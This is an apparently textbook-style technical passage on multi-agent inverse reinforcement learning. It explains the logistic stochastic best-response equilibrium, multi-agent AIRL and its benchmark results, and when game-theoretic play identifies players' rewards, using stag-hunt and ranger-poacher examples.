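To fit rewards by likelihood, one needs a rule that turns any set of rewards into a single distribution of behaviour. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply one, the logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium. They define it by a sampling procedure. For a game with a single round and an entropy weight of 1, it runs as follows:

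1. Give every player an arbitrary action.
2. Take one player and hold the others' actions fixed. Redraw this player's action, with probability proportional to exp of its reward against those actions.
3. Go on to the next player, and repeat forever.

The equilibrium is the long-run distribution of the players' combined actions. For a game with T steps, the procedure starts at the last step and works backwards. At each earlier step, the players redraw their actions in the same way, with Q values in place of rewards. These Q values include the rewards and entropy bonuses from later steps, given the behaviour already computed for those steps.

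With an entropy weight of 1, the two hunters both choose stag 81% of the time, both choose hare 11% of the time and mismatch 8% of the time. If each chose stag equally often but independently, they would mismatch 25% of the time. Their equilibrium choices are therefore correlated, as if the hunters watched each other before settling. A hunter chooses stag with probability 0.953 when the other has chosen stag and 0.269 when the other has chosen hare. The log-odds are 3 and −1, which equal the differences in reward between stag and hare in the two cases. If the hunters chose independently, their choices would reveal only an average of these two differences.

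The procedure works properly only if the probabilities in step 2 all fit one joint distribution, as they do when the players share a reward. They don't in a game where player 1 earns 1 if two coins match and −1 if they differ, and player 2 earns the opposite. When a player redraws its coin, it gets the result it wants 88% of the time. If player 2 always goes last, the coins match only 12% of the time, and an observer would infer that player 1 wants them to differ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is approximate in such cases. They cite evidence that it works well when the probabilities come from a large data set, but this does not help when the players' rewards really are opposed.

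### One discriminator per player

The joint distribution usually has no convenient formula, so Yu and colleagues replace the likelihood with a pseudolikelihood. This multiplies together each player's probability of its own action given the actions of the others. Taking logs, the objective is

Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions and the sum runs over demonstrations, steps and players i. With ten players and five actions each, normalising the joint distribution in one state means summing over nearly ten million combinations. Normalising one player's conditional distribution takes five terms.

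Yu and colleagues state that, with unlimited demonstrations, this objective gives the same answer as the full likelihood. Their proof shows that the objective's gradient is zero at the true rewards. That step requires the players' actual conditional probabilities to equal those in step 2, which they do for the hunters but not in the coin game.

Multi-agent AIRL then approximates this objective by giving each player its own discriminator,

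Dᵢ = exp fᵢ / (exp fᵢ + πᵢ(aᵢ|s)),

and training learner i to maximise fᵢ − log πᵢ. The score has the familiar two parts, gᵢ(s,aᵢ) + γhᵢ(s') − hᵢ(s).

Yu and colleagues write that, at the optimum, each policy approximates the expert's and each score approximates the expert's advantage. If the learners copy the experts perfectly, every discriminator outputs 1/2, so fᵢ = log πᵢ(aᵢ|s), as with a single expert. This log probability is conditioned only on the state, whereas the pseudolikelihood also conditions on the other players' actions. The discriminator therefore discards the correlations that would show how one player's reward depends on another's action. If the experts choose independently in each state, each score is the expert's soft advantage when the others' policies are fixed. If their choices are correlated, learners who choose independently cannot copy them exactly.

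The reward head takes the player's action as an input as well as the state, so it is no longer guaranteed to find the true reward. Restricting it to states would not restore the guarantee, because the other players' choices can make the next state random from one player's point of view, even if the game itself is deterministic.

### Scores and reward correlations

Yu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In navigation, three agents cooperate to reach three landmarks. In communication, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In keep-away, a runner tries to reach a target and a blocker tries to stop it. The learners had 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The table gives average scores under the true reward, along with the reported correlations between the learned and true rewards.

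| Task | Expert's score | GAIL's score | AIRL's score | GAIL's correlation | AIRL's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −43.2 | −52.8 | −47.5 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Communication | −12.71 | −12.81 | −12.73 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Keep-away, learned runner | −6.80 | −6.98 | −6.79 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Keep-away, learned blocker | −6.80 | −6.92 | −7.37 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

GAIL and AIRL here are the multi-agent versions. Both keep-away rows give the runner's score when a learned agent plays against an expert, so a lower score in the last row means a better blocker. AIRL's blocker did better than the expert's, so a better score here does not mean a closer copy of the expert. For communication and the learned runner, the methods differ by less than the reported spread between runs.

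The correlations are more impressive. In navigation, GAIL's correlation started high and fell sharply during training, as expected of a discriminator that ends up flat, while AIRL's stayed high. But the correlations were computed on totals for whole trajectories. Potential shaping affects those totals only through the first and last states, so a reward that would fail in a changed game could also correlate well. Yu and colleagues did not retrain players in a changed game or against new opponents.

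In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) criticise the method for needing too much interaction and having been tested with few agents. Their version reuses old experience, and they tested it with up to 16 agents. New agents trained on its rewards matched the experts better than those trained on earlier methods' rewards. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that the experts' rewards were recovered, because the trivial reward log π can also pass a retraining test in the original game. The experts also took the most probable action every time, so they were not soft-optimal.

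### What play reveals about a player's reward

Suppose a game has two players with policies μ and ν, who choose independently and have an entropy weight of 1. Freihaut and Ramponi show that player 1's reward R must satisfy

Σ_b ν(b|s) R(s,a,b) = log μ(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_b ν(b|s) Σₛ' P(s'|s,a,b) V(s').

This is Cao and colleagues' formula for a single expert, with the reward and the transitions averaged over player 2's actions b. As before, the value V(s) is free in every state. The formula also constrains only the average of R over b, not its individual entries. In a single-round game with m actions for player 1 and n for player 2, player 1's behaviour gives m − 1 constraints on mn rewards.

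Rewards are somewhat easier to recover in zero-sum games, because both players' choices are evidence about the same payoff table. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives m + n − 2 linear equations from the two policies, where m and n are the numbers of actions available to each player. With five actions each, there are eight equations for 25 payoffs. If the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, the policies determine the weights if and only if the equations have rank d, so d can be at most m + n − 2.

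Other kinds of structure can also help. Suppose the observer knows that the two hunters have the same reward table and that their entropy weights are 2 and 1. The hunters choose stag with probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.89, respectively. These probabilities give the observer two different averages of the same two reward differences, and solving for the differences gives about 3 and −1. If the weights were equal, the hunters would behave identically at their equilibrium and the observer would have only one equation.

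### A ranger and a poacher

An unidentified reward is harmful when someone uses it to plan. Suppose a ranger patrols either the north or the south of a reserve, and a poacher hunts in one of the two areas without knowing where the ranger is. The ranger has always chosen the area by coin toss, and the poacher has an entropy weight of 1. The table gives two possible rewards for the poacher.

| Poacher's area | Ranger's area | Cautious poacher's reward | Undeterred poacher's reward |
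|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0 | 2 |
| North | South | 4 | 2 |
| South | North | 2 | 1 |
| South | South | 0 | 1 |

Against the coin toss, both poachers earn an average of 2 in the north and 1 in the south, so both go north with probability e²/(e² + e) = 0.731. Multi-agent AIRL would learn a score of −0.313 for north and −1.313 for south for either poacher, and it could not distinguish the two however many more observations it had.

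Now suppose the ranger wants to be in the same area as the poacher and patrols the north with probability q. The cautious poacher's log-odds of going north are 4(1 − q) − 2q = 4 − 6q, while the undeterred poacher's log-odds stay at 1.

| Ranger's policy | Chance of catching the cautious poacher | Chance of catching the undeterred poacher |
|---|---|---|
| North half the time | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| North 59% of the time | 0.520 | 0.542 |
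| Always north | 0.119 | 0.731 |

The second row is the best policy against the cautious poacher, and the third is best against the undeterred one. A ranger who plans for the undeterred poacher but faces the cautious one catches the poacher 12% of the time instead of 52%.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this kind of loss when a leader commits to a policy and a soft-optimal follower responds to it. Under their criterion, strategic identifiability, a leader who plans with the learned reward must do almost as well as one who knows the follower's true reward, but the two rewards need not be equal. The ranger's loss of 0.40 does not meet this criterion.

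They prove that observing a fixed pair of policies is not always enough even for this weaker goal. For any fixed leader policy, they construct two followers who respond to it by choosing evenly between two actions. If the leader changes its policy, one follower shifts towards the first action and the other away from it. A leader who wants the follower to take the first action should therefore change its policy in opposite directions for the two followers, but it can't tell from the records which one it faces. With an entropy weight of 1 and leader rewards between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a loss below about 0.08 with a probability above one half.

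### Varying the leader's policy

Each new leader policy reveals a different average of the follower's rewards. If the ranger switches to always patrolling the north, the cautious poacher's log-odds of going north fall from 1 to −2, while the undeterred poacher's do not change. Write x for the poacher's reward in the north minus its reward in the south when the ranger is in the north, and y for the same difference when the ranger is in the south. The poacher's behavior under the two patrols gives (x + y)/2 and x, which are enough to predict its response to every possible patrol.

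The observer still cannot recover the whole table, because adding 10 to both of the poacher's rewards whenever the ranger is in the north would not change the poacher's choices, as with the sunny-day bonus in the previous section. So the reward is strategically identified but not fully identified.

The leader's policies need to differ substantially. Suppose the observer wants to estimate y − x, which measures how strongly the ranger deters the cautious poacher, with a standard error of 0.5. If the ranger's two policies are the coin toss and always going north, about 230 observations under each are enough. If the policies are patrolling the north 50% and 51% of the time, the observer needs about 400,000 under each.

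Bergerault and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for a follower whose reward is a weighted sum of d known features. After a warm-up phase, the leader repeatedly picks the policy whose response should be most informative, given the data so far, and refits the weights by maximum likelihood. After K rounds, the leader's loss is at most proportional to d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors. In the worst case, no method can do better than a constant times √(d/K), so the algorithm has the best possible dependence on K. The warm-up that the theorem requires can be very long, since it grows exponentially as the follower becomes more decisive. On a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat methods that learned from fixed policies, even though some of them had the advantage of observing players already at equilibrium.

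These results cover repeated single-round games, and Bergerault and colleagues leave games with changing states open. In a single-round game, a user of multi-agent AIRL could apply the same idea by collecting demonstrations against several different opponents, training a separate score for each, and solving for the reward differences that explain them all.
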